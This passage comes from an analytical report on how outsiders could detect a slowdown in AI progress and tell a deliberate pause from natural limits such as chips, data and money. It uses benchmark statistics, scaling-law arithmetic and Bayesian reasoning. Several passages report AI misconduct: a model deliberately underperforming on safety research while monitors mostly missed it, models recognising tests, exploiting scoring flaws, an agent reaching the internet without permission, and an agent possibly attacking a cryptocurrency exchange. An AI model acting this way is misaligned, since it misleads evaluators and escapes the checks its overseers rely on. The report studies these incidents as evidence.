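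There are also few data points. Running and checking METR's tests takes at least one or two weeks per model, and METR doesn't try to cover every release. As of the summer, its list had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Epoch AI covers far more models, but most of them set no record. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted how long GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, whose lead of 0.3 points was far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. An outsider could reasonably have called that year a plateau, but the record then rose by 36 points in 27 months.

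The choice of test can by itself determine whether progress appears to have slowed. According to Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis when it came out in September 2026, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gained 2 points on the company's index for coding agents. Yet Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems, called it "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". His remark appears in OpenAI's launch announcement, so it is hardly a neutral selection, but it is consistent with the scores, because a model can improve a lot at one thing and not at all on average.

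All these tests favour work that a computer can mark, and companies train models on that kind of work because automatic marking supplies the training signal. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projected horizons with data from inside two companies on real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would not hide a slowdown, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections from June to October. If that is right, a slowdown in AI research, the work that pacing is supposed to control, might not show up in the public charts. Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about most things in their 2025 conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, but agreed that measuring how companies use AI internally would reveal far more than benchmarks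 alone.

### Models that do worse than they can

Test scores also measure capability accurately only if the model is trying. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had worked below its ability on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. Models may also recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended). A model that can tell when it is being tested could score low on purpose, or a company could train it to do so.

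Neither finding is about capability benchmarks, and nobody has shown that hidden ability has distorted the trends. The hidden ability would also have to keep growing to look like a slowdown. Suppose real horizons double every four months and a company wants them to appear to double every eight. After a year it must hide 1.5 doublings, so a model with a real horizon of 28 hours has to score as if its horizon were 10 hours on every test that outsiders run. After two years the gap is a factor of eight. That seems hard to keep up on public models, which thousands of people use for real work, but much easier on a model that only a few evaluators see.

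Cheating inflates scores. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring. Scores fall without any loss of ability if evaluators get better at catching this, and they can keep rising through a real slowdown if models get better at hiding it.

### A change of pace that analysts did detect

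AI progress sped up in 2024, and the effort it took to establish this shows how hard a slowdown would be to find. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its index had accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and METR's time horizons by 40% in October 2024, weeks before press reports that AI had hit a wall. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then tested the finding more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier part of each series and checked which best predicted the scores of the following six months.

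On three of four measures, two straight lines described progress best, one for older models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, five months after the break that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. The fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could have gone undetected.

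Even when the pace roughly doubled, careful analysts needed well over a year of data to identify the change, and their later estimate of when it began still differed from their earlier one by more than a few months. The shape of the curve also gives no early warning of a slowdown. METR explains that growth towards a ceiling looks exponential at first, and that tiny differences in the early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

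### How many months a slowdown takes to show

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how long it takes to detect a slowdown. Suppose that capability has been doubling every 4 months and then starts doubling every 8. One comparable AI model comes out each month, and its score scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The observer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change. In the usual two-sided test, the expected effect must then be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times its standard error.

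The old pace is 0.25 doublings a month and the new one is 0.125, so each month puts the models another 0.125 doublings behind the old trend. Assume first that the observer knows the old trend exactly, knows the month of the change, and knows that the new trend starts where the old one ended. After *n* months, the ratio of effect to error is

0.125 × √(1² + 2² + … + *n*²) / 0.5.

After six months this is 0.125 × 9.54 / 0.5 = 2.39, which is too small. After seven it is 0.125 × 11.83 / 0.5 = 2.96, so the observer needs seven months.

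A more cautious observer might ignore where the old trend ended and estimate the new slope from the new models alone. The sum of squares then becomes *n*(*n*² − 1)/12, because each month's distance is measured from the middle of the new series. The ratio is 2.62 after eleven months and 2.99 after twelve, so the wait rises to twelve months.

A one-off delay is harder to find than a lasting change. Suppose a company loses six weeks, about as long as the delay Anthropic reported, and then continues at its old pace. Every later model is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 doublings below the old line, and the shortfall never grows. Averaging *n* models gives a ratio of 0.375 × √*n* / 0.5, which first exceeds 2.80 at fourteen models. Halving the pace for three months causes the same shortfall and would be about as hard to see afterwards.

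All these figures rest on assumptions that favor the observer, especially the assumption that the observer knows the old trend exactly. In practice, observers have to estimate it from earlier models, and a small error in the slope causes a forecast error that grows with every month they extend the line. The table repeats the calculation for an observer who knows when the change happened but has only 24 earlier monthly models from which to estimate the old trend.

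| What happens | Later models needed if the old trend is certain | Later models needed with 24 earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops | 5 | 6 |
| The pace halves | 7 | 10 |
| The pace falls by a quarter | 11 | 22 |
| One delay of six weeks | 14 | about 165 |

The last number equals nearly fourteen years of monthly releases. After fourteen models, the observer has only a 23% chance of noticing the delay. The cautious method, which estimates the new slope afresh, still takes twelve months because it does not depend on where the old line ended.

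Half a doubling of scatter is also optimistic for current time horizon estimates. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings, and that for Opus 4.6 to 0.93. All models tested on the same tasks share part of that error, so the scatter around the trend is smaller than the intervals suggest. But if the scatter did reach 0.93 doublings, seven months would become eleven, even if the old trend were known exactly. The statistical model also assumes that the errors for successive AI models are independent, which is doubtful when one company builds each model on the last.

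Outsiders often won't know when a slowdown began. Searching for the most convincing starting month, or testing again every month until something turns up, raises the risk of mistaking a chance pattern for a slowdown well above 5%. To bring that risk back down, the observer must demand stronger evidence, and so wait longer.

### What public scores can reveal

On these figures, public scores can reveal a complete halt after about half a year and a halving of the pace after most of a year. A reduction of a quarter takes one to two years to show, by which time the tests may have changed. A single delay must be much longer than six weeks to be detected. With 24 earlier models and a year of later ones, an observer could reliably detect a delay only if it set progress back by at least about three and a half months. The lag between internal and public models adds to all of these times.

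Epoch AI's index allows a rough check because it has less scatter than the worked example. Its record-setting models lie about 1.2 points from the trend line, which is one month of progress rather than two. Epoch AI also publishes a range that it expects to contain the next record-setter's score 90% of the time. If public capability had frozen at Fable 5's score on June 9, 2026, the bottom of the range would have risen above that score in mid-September, a little over three months later. If capability had instead kept growing at half its old pace, it would have fallen below the range after about six months. These times are somewhat shorter than those in the table, although new records come less than once a month.

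The summer of 2026 came close to being such a case. When Epoch AI took its data on September 1, no public model had beaten Fable 5 for twelve weeks, and the record was 2.7 points below the trend. That was still within the expected range, so Epoch AI's method gave no grounds for announcing a slowdown. Such an announcement would have been wrong, at least for Anthropic. METR estimated that the company had been improving its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Globaia notes that this estimate is higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because METR counted newer models that the public had not seen.

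## How AI progress could stall without anyone choosing it

A *natural limit* is a technical, physical or economic obstacle that slows AI progress whatever developers want. The usual candidates are diminishing returns to scale and shortages of data, chips, electricity, money and new ideas. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, found none that would clearly stop training runs from growing before 2030. Epoch AI's estimates from 2026 give more reason for concern about chips and money.

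### What a fixed improvement costs

A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next piece of data, so lower is better. According to TIME, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that more data and computing power improved models at a mathematically predictable rate, and OpenAI coined the term "scaling laws" for this in 2020. A common form of the law is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* / *C*^α,

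where *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute used in training. *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Developers estimate *A* and α from smaller runs.

To shrink the gap between the loss and the floor from *g*₁ to *g*₂, a developer has to multiply compute by (*g*₁ / *g*₂)^(1/α). The table uses illustrative values of 1.70 for the floor, 0.15 for α, and 2.00 for the latest model's loss. It shows how much more compute each further 0.05 reduction in loss requires, and how long that takes if compute quadruples every year.

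| Loss falls from | to | Compute must grow by a factor of | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.95 | 3.4 | 11 months |
| 1.95 | 1.90 | 4.4 | 13 months |
| 1.90 | 1.85 | 6.8 | 17 months |
| 1.85 | 1.80 | 15 | 23 months |
| 1.80 | 1.75 | 102 | 40 months |

In this example, the last step takes almost four times as long as the first, even though the law holds throughout and compute keeps growing exponentially.

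People who say that scaling is "hitting a wall" may mean that each further increase in scale is harder to finance and supply, or that the scaling law itself has failed. Epoch AI found the first claim compelling but found little public evidence that the law has failed.

### Why a smooth loss does not mean smooth progress

Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, but users care whether the model can finish a job. Suppose a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes only 0.5% of such jobs. If its error rate halves, it finishes 8%. Two more halvings raise that to 28% and then 53%. An observer would see the model suddenly go from useless to good at the job, although its error rate had been falling steadily. The next two halvings raise the completion rate to 73% and then 86%, so the same steady improvement eventually looks like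 a plateau.

Epoch AI found that training compute accounts for only about 45% of the variation in many models' scores on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. Once models show some ability at a task, scaling them up usually improves that ability predictably. But while they still score no better than chance, it is hard to predict how much more compute they need before they start to improve.

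### Running out of text

Larger models need more data to train efficiently, and Epoch AI found that the training sets of language models have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At that growth rate, even ten times as much text would delay exhaustion by only 2.3 years.

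Images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock of training data tenfold or more, if training on them improves the abilities people want. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor pointed out in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that Google would probably keep YouTube's videos from its competitors. Developers can also have models generate training data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems into trillions of tokens for training its reasoning model R1. Generating data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI therefore expects training runs to keep growing after human-written text runs out.

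### Chips and electricity

According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, the computing power of the largest training systems has been growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year. GPT-4's training run in 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a site due in 2026 would be large enough for a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The chip industry has not grown quite that fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's quadrupled. OpenAI could outpace the total because it and Anthropic together still had only 15 to 20% of it. If they start at 20% and keep quadrupling while the world triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five, around the end of 2030. If four or five companies grow this fast, they will hold nearly all AI compute sooner, and can then expand only as fast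 as the chip industry does.

The industry may not keep tripling its stock of computing capacity either. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. The slowdown is not due to weak demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates, with high uncertainty, that demand for tokens is growing about 10 times a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4 times. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on new capacity, and that customers were still asking for more.

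Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a new data centre takes one to two years, and building a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

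So far, spending has not followed that forecast. It assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* now shows OpenAI's compute spending tripling every year and Anthropic's quadrupling, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of this growth comes from higher prices. Epoch AI noted in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% that year.

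Electricity looks like a less pressing constraint. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A company that cannot get enough power in one place can split a training run between several data centres. Epoch AI did not expect power to be an obstacle before 2030, though individual sites can still wait years for a power plant.

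### Money

Epoch AI estimated that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June, it projected that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, the companies would need savings, loans or new investors to keep expanding.

In 2025, Epoch AI thought existing spending plans would support growth until at least 2028. It calculates that once frontier companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year for them to keep quadrupling their compute. Starting from 1% of world output, five doublings would bring that spending to 32%. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

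### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easier improvements first. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. A team of constant size that needed 8 months for one doubling would need 12 for the next, then 18, then 27. To keep doubling efficiency every 8 months, a company would have to increase its research effort by half each time.

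AI systems could supply much of the research effort, but they need compute for their experiments. Epoch AI expects a slowdown in compute to make new methods harder to find, because researchers would run fewer or smaller experiments. Nobody can reliably predict when a lack of new ideas would stall progress, because nobody knows how many useful ideas remain.

### The trace each limit would leave

Most of these limits would slow progress gradually, because existing chips and methods keep working. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year, from 1 unit to 3, and annual spending then stays flat. Each dollar has been buying about 30% more computing power every year, so the same spending that added 2 units in the past year adds 2.6 in the next. If no chips are retired, the stock grows by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third.

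Prices help distinguish the causes of a stall. If chips are scarce, buyers bid against one another, and spending rises faster than the compute it buys. If money is scarce, spending levels off and chips get cheaper. If power is scarce, companies have chips they cannot switch on. If returns are diminishing or ideas are scarce, companies can get all the compute they pay for, but their models improve less for the money.

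| Limit | When it could bind | Shape | Who slows down | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Already at work | Gradual bend | Everyone using the same methods | Rises, with falling returns |
| Text | 2026 to 2032 | Gradual, and worst where computers cannot check answers | Almost everyone, later for owners of private data | Shifts to generated and specialist data |
| Chips | About 2028 to 2030 | Gradual bend | Everyone, first those without supply contracts | Rises faster than compute |
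| Electricity | After 2030, sooner at some sites | Delays at particular sites | Companies in the affected regions | Rises, with chips standing idle |
| Money | From about 2028, or whenever investors lose confidence | Gradual for the industry, sudden for a company that loses its funding | The weakest companies first | Flat or falling |
| Ideas | Unknown | Long gaps between jumps | Everyone, until someone finds a new method | Rises, with falling returns |

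The table is a simplification, because several limits can apply at once and companies will try to get around them. If progress suddenly stopped at every company at the same time, the cause would more likely be an outside event, such as a war that cut off the supply of chips, or a joint decision to hold back. The next section compares the traces of such a decision with those described here.

### The wall of late 2024

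According to TIME, The Information reported in November 2024 that there were doubts inside OpenAI about an unreleased model called Orion, which had not met expectations in internal tests. Within days, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading companies were getting diminishing returns from larger models. Together, the three reports described trouble at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once a strong believer in scale, said that the gains from larger models had plateaued. Marcus, who had warned of a wall since 2022, concluded that AI had now hit it and suggested that fresh data might have run out.

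Anthropic replied that it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws, and Altman wrote that "there is no wall". These denials were weak evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI both needed investors to believe in continued progress. Sutskever had an interest too, because his new company had much less computing power than its rivals and stood to gain if scale stopped mattering.

Outsiders made better counter-arguments. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told TIME that people were forgetting how long the earlier gaps between models had been. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3 and used about 100 times as much compute. Only 19 months had passed since GPT-4, and another hundredfold increase would take up to a million chips, more than any known cluster had.

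Narayanan and colleagues accepted that companies had trained larger models without releasing them, but saw several possible reasons. A training run might have failed for technical reasons, the model might have been too underwhelming to release, or the company might still have been trying to improve it. These cases all look the same from outside. The European think tank CFG argued in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* that pretraining was only one stage of development and that reasoning models had opened another route to progress. It compared AI to the car industry when gains from better combustion engines were slowing and the first hybrid and electric cars were coming out.

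CFG's argument held up best. On Epoch AI's index, the best conventional model at the time of the reports scored 134.3, but o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier, scored 136.6. In December, OpenAI released the full o1, which scored 142.7. That was 6 points above o1-mini, equal to a year of progress at the rate of conventional models. By June 2026, 21 months after o1-mini's release, the record was 26 points above o1-mini's score. At the old rate, it would have been about 10 points above.

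Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and scored 137.6, five points below o1. Judged as a conventional model, however, it was about 2 points above the trend. Epoch AI also compared it with GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests and found roughly the improvement that its greater scale predicted. OpenAI's staff may have been disappointed, but that would be evidence about their expectations as much as about the scaling laws. Sevilla had the impression from conversations at OpenAI and Anthropic that people expected the next models to write a PhD thesis.

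The press reports may well have been accurate, but it was a mistake to treat trouble with one stage of training as a limit on AI progress as a whole. The three companies' simultaneous difficulties could even have reflected a real shared limit, such as a shortage of text, but they could still make progress by putting more compute into reasoning. An outsider who sees progress from one method level off should therefore check whether companies have another. Anyone could have done so in November 2024, because the first reasoning models were already public.

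### The sceptics' strongest case

Sceptics of continued scaling can now argue, without claiming that AI has hit a wall, that the growth of the past few years came from increases that companies cannot repeat. The figures on chips and spending support this argument. Frontier companies can take a larger share of the world's compute only until they have most of it, and capital spending that starts at 1% of world output cannot keep doubling for long.

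Reinforcement learning may also have offered only a one-time chance to scale up with little extra compute. When it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase brings it level with pretraining and adds 82%, and a third multiplies the total by 5.5. In 2025, Epoch AI cited reports that reinforcement learning could soon use as much compute as pretraining. If so, companies will soon be unable to increase it tenfold without a large increase in total compute.

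Finally, sceptics can question whether the scores reflect practical usefulness. Narayanan and colleagues predicted in 2024 that reasoning would help most with problems that have clear correct answers. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarised a trial of six models on the organisation's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index. If high scores do not lead to dependable work, investors may stop paying for larger training runs before chips or power become scarce.

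Customers have so far demanded less of AI models than Epoch AI does. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so a model can evidently earn a great deal without replacing an employee. The sceptics' case is much weaker as an account of current progress than as a forecast of slower growth in compute around 2028 to 2030.

The size of the resulting slowdown in capabilities is less certain. Under the illustrative scaling law above, the gap between loss and its floor shrinks by 19% a year when compute quadruples annually, but would shrink by only 4% a year if compute grew by 30%. Better algorithms could make up some or all of the difference, particularly if AI systems do more of the research. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to halt in 2029, because companies can keep training new models with the compute they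 already have.

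## Telling a chosen slowdown from a natural limit

The scores of the best public models could stop rising for at least four reasons. Developers may be holding back, or they may have run into a natural limit. They may still be improving their models but keeping the best ones private. Or they may have moved people and compute to other work, such as serving customers, making models cheaper or fixing their own security. More than one of these can be true at once, even at a single company.

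OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is hard to classify for this reason. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent without permission to use the internet had found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. On October 23, OpenAI announced that it was training its most advanced models again, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

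*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the first pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development". The same facts also fit the explanation that OpenAI had to repair leaky test environments before it could work normally. They partly fit a shift of effort too, because OpenAI moved staff and compute to security.

### Weighing the rival explanations

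To attribute a slowdown, an observer compares how well each explanation predicts the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. For restraint (*R*), a natural limit (*N*) and a piece of evidence *E*, the rule in odds form is

P(*R* | *E*) / P(*N* | *E*) = [P(*R*) / P(*N*)] × [P(*E* | *R*) / P(*E* | *N*)].

The left-hand side is the odds of restraint against a natural limit after the observer sees the evidence. The first ratio on the right is the odds beforehand. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence under restraint divided by its probability under a natural limit. Even striking evidence leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally probable under both.

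In this example, a company's public models have hardly improved for a year. An observer starts with the probabilities in the first row of the table and then learns four things. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Restraint | Natural limit | Withheld releases | Shift of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| The company says it has slowed training for safety | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
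| Several employees say the same | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Power use at its main training site falls by a third | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| A rival that promised nothing overtakes it and keeps improving | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability afterwards | 93% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

The odds of restraint rather than a natural limit start at 1 to 4. The four likelihood ratios (3, 3, 2.5 and 6) multiply to 135, which raises the odds to about 34 to 1. The bottom row is the product of each column, scaled so that the row adds up to 100%.

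This is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another under each explanation, and here they probably aren't. The employees may know only what management told them. In the extreme case, they would repeat the announcement whatever the real cause, so their statements would add no further evidence. Leaving those statements out lowers the probability of restraint from 93% to 79%.

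The fall in power use may be connected to the announcement too, since a failed training run leaves chips idle and gives management a motive to talk about safety. Suppose that 60% of companies that hit a natural limit and then claim to have slowed for safety show such a fall, rather than 20%. The probability of restraint then drops to 69%. Under the same assumption, an observer who initially gave restraint a 3% probability instead of 10% would end at 39%, which is not enough to rely on.

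### Chips, electricity and what they are used for

Chip orders show what a company expected to need when it placed them. Because data centres take a year or two to build, a company that decides to slow down today will keep receiving chips it ordered earlier, and so will one that has privately lost faith in larger models. A company planning only a short pause has no reason to cancel its orders, and a company that does cancel may have run out of money.

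Idle chips would be better evidence of a deliberate slowdown, but companies rarely need to leave chips idle, because demand for AI services is growing so fast that they can usually switch chips from training to serving customers. Busy chips are therefore very weak evidence against a deliberate slowdown. Chips may also be idle because they are waiting for a power connection or a repair. In August, OpenAI still had many Astra workloads paused because it had not yet moved them to more secure systems, so some of its capacity may have been idle partly by choice and partly for engineering reasons.

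Outsiders can estimate a data centre's electricity use more easily than they can learn what its chips are doing. A large fall in electricity use makes it unlikely that the company has only moved the same chips to other work. But the company could have cancelled a training run, had one fail, or moved training elsewhere. If electricity use stays level, observers learn almost nothing, because chips switched from training to serving customers still use electricity.

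A breakdown of how a company divides its compute would be far more useful, though outsiders normally have to rely on the company's own account. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was giving more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, the monitored work would have to shrink by a sixth. That is a substantial cut, but a company whose compute triples every year would make up for it in two months.

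Percentages can mislead in the same way. If a company cuts capability work from 80% of its compute to 60% while the total triples, capability work still gets 2.25 times as much compute as before. It can also be unclear which work counts as capability work. OpenAI classes improvements to reward models, which score another model's attempts during training, as alignment work because they discourage cheating. But a model that can't cheat in training may well learn the task better too, so the same compute may serve both alignment and capability.

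### What staff do, say and publish

A company short of money tends to stop hiring. A company that is temporarily slowing down by choice should want to keep its researchers for the restart and might move some to safety work. Job advertisements would show part of this difference. But a company that hands research over to AI may also hire fewer people while its progress speeds up.

Staff departures are just as ambiguous. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would leave without a pause. If Freedman is right, the pause was real restraint, but OpenAI also had a practical motive that might disappear once its staff had calmed down.

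Employees' statements deserve more weight when they describe something the employees have seen and others could discover if they were false. In September, Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference" for its most capable models had stopped. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights, so this was a broad and specific claim that an inspector with access to the records could check. The July statement only asked the government to act, so it is not evidence that anyone had slowed down.

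Narayanan and colleagues generally advise against deferring to insiders. They argue that access to unreleased models puts insiders only a few months ahead, and that whistleblowers who warned about AI relied mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. They make an exception for safety procedures at OpenAI, where whistleblowers did reveal new facts. That exception matters for attributing a slowdown, because whether the directors turned down a training run they could have afforded is also a fact about procedure. An employee who saw the decision can report it much more reliably than they can judge whether the run would have worked.

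Accurate statements can still be incomplete. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce AI found evidence of another possible incident, in which an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it.

Researchers who stop publishing may be keeping their work secret, even if they seem to have nothing to report. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway recounts how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through Western journals in early 1942 for reactions to his own work on nuclear fission, and noticed that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, which was true of the Americans and the British, and he wrote to Stalin in April.

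Flyorov's inference was strong because many scientists had suddenly stopped publishing at once, in a field that had been full of new results. The same silence from AI companies would be less informative, because they have kept their best methods secret for years for commercial reasons. If their researchers suddenly stopped writing about a promising method, the most likely explanation would be that the companies were using it. Stalin's government also did not have to rely on the journals, because Soviet spies had been sending reports on the British project since 1941.

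### Comparing one company with another

A sudden slowdown at every company at once suggests a joint decision, unless an outside event such as a war caused it. But outsiders may see only the announcements, and three companies might admit in the same month to difficulties that began half a year apart. In explaining the wave of pessimism in late 2024, Narayanan and colleagues point out that once one company admits to problems, the others find it easier to do the same. Reasoning models also made such admissions less embarrassing, since companies could say they were moving to a better method.

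On August 14, 2026, Anthropic said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Four days later, Axios reported OpenAI's pause. If one leading company pauses while a close rival with similar chips and methods sees no need to, a limit common to both is unlikely to be the cause. The company that paused more likely chose to or had a problem of its own.

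Competition authorities have long dealt with a similar problem, because cartel members who restrict output to raise prices can blame rising costs or weak demand. In his 1983 paper *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Robert Porter examined a cartel of railroads that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s. After accounting for the season and for competition from Great Lakes steamships, he found that the railroads still switched between price wars and periods when they charged more and carried less. The cartel was legal and public at the time, so Porter could compare his results with contemporary reports of when it had broken down.

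In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (2003), Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye used Bayes' rule to compare competition with collusion as explanations for construction firms' bids on road work in the American Midwest. They took their starting probabilities about the firms' costs from industry experts. The equivalent for AI would be to estimate how much each company would be expected to slow given its chips, money and data, and then check whether the companies still slow down together after accounting for those estimates.

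That would be much harder than it was for Porter, who had 328 weeks of prices and shipments. AI observers have a few dozen comparable models and very rough figures for their costs. It is also hard to use cartel screens to tell an explicit agreement from companies watching one another and acting alike, and with AI the distinction could matter a great deal in court.

The progress of companies outside an agreement is probably the best evidence available without inspection. If an outsider overtakes the companies that claim to be holding back and keeps improving with similar resources, those companies had not reached a general limit. However, the outsider might have something the others lack, as Google does with YouTube's videos. Catching up shows much less, because a follower can copy methods and learn from the leader's models. The Chinese models that were closing the gap in 2026 were therefore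 weak evidence of whether the frontier could advance. If every outsider stalls at the leader's level, the reason may be a natural limit or just that they have no one left to copy.

### What happens when the slowdown ends

A company that has been holding back should have unused chips, untried methods or cancelled projects, and speed up soon after it stops. A company that has hit a natural limit can't speed up just by deciding to. But the speed-up can be seen only after the slowdown is over, when anyone who needed to know the cause has already had to act.

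Oil analysts had to wait years for such evidence about Saudi Arabia. In the mid-2000s, oil prices rose but Saudi output did not. The investment banker Matthew Simmons argued in *Twilight in the Desert* (2005) that the country's ageing fields were close to decline. Saudi officials replied that they had spare capacity and too few buyers. When output fell in 2006 even though more drilling rigs were at work, Stuart Staniford, on the website The Oil Drum, took this as a sign of depletion. But a country building up capacity for later would also have needed more rigs.

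By the summer of 2008, Saudi output was back to about its 2005 level. In April 2020, during a price war with Russia, the state company Aramco reported a record of 12.1 million barrels in one day. Simmons had been wrong about how soon Saudi output would decline. But the 2020 record did not prove that Saudi Arabia could have pumped much more in 2006, because Aramco had opened large new fields in the meantime. Similarly, if AI researchers found a better method during a pause, a quick recovery afterward would not prove that they could have made faster progress before finding it. The recovery might also come from models that the company had finished earlier and kept private.

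OpenAI's restart provides only weak evidence for telling a chosen slowdown from a natural limit. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was among the leaders on Epoch AI's index, so the company was still at the frontier after the pauses. A month is too short to tell how much of that model came from training after October 23.

On the whole, OpenAI's pauses look like restraint, though brief and reactive. The company had already committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and it paused when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. A reason given in advance is harder to dismiss as an excuse. The repairs also seem to have been real. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments and had its strongest models attack them, which revealed new routes to the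 internet.

The evidence has two weaknesses. OpenAI itself judged whether Astra had reached the threshold, and by August it was rewriting the framework. It is also unclear how freely OpenAI chose to hold back. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, thinks of pacing as companies taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. That may be the right test for safety, but predicting whether OpenAI would hold back again, even if nothing had gone wrong, requires distinguishing chosen delays from forced ones.

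### Testing for a limit with small training runs

Inspectors could test for one natural limit, diminishing returns, more directly. They would have the company train a series of small models and see whether more compute still improved them:

1. The company shows the inspectors its current best training method and the data it uses.
2. The inspectors choose several sizes of run, each ten times as large as the last, and watch the company carry them out.
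3. They fit a scaling law to the results and use it to predict the loss of the company's largest existing model.
4. If the prediction is right and the curve is still falling, a larger run would probably bring a further improvement.

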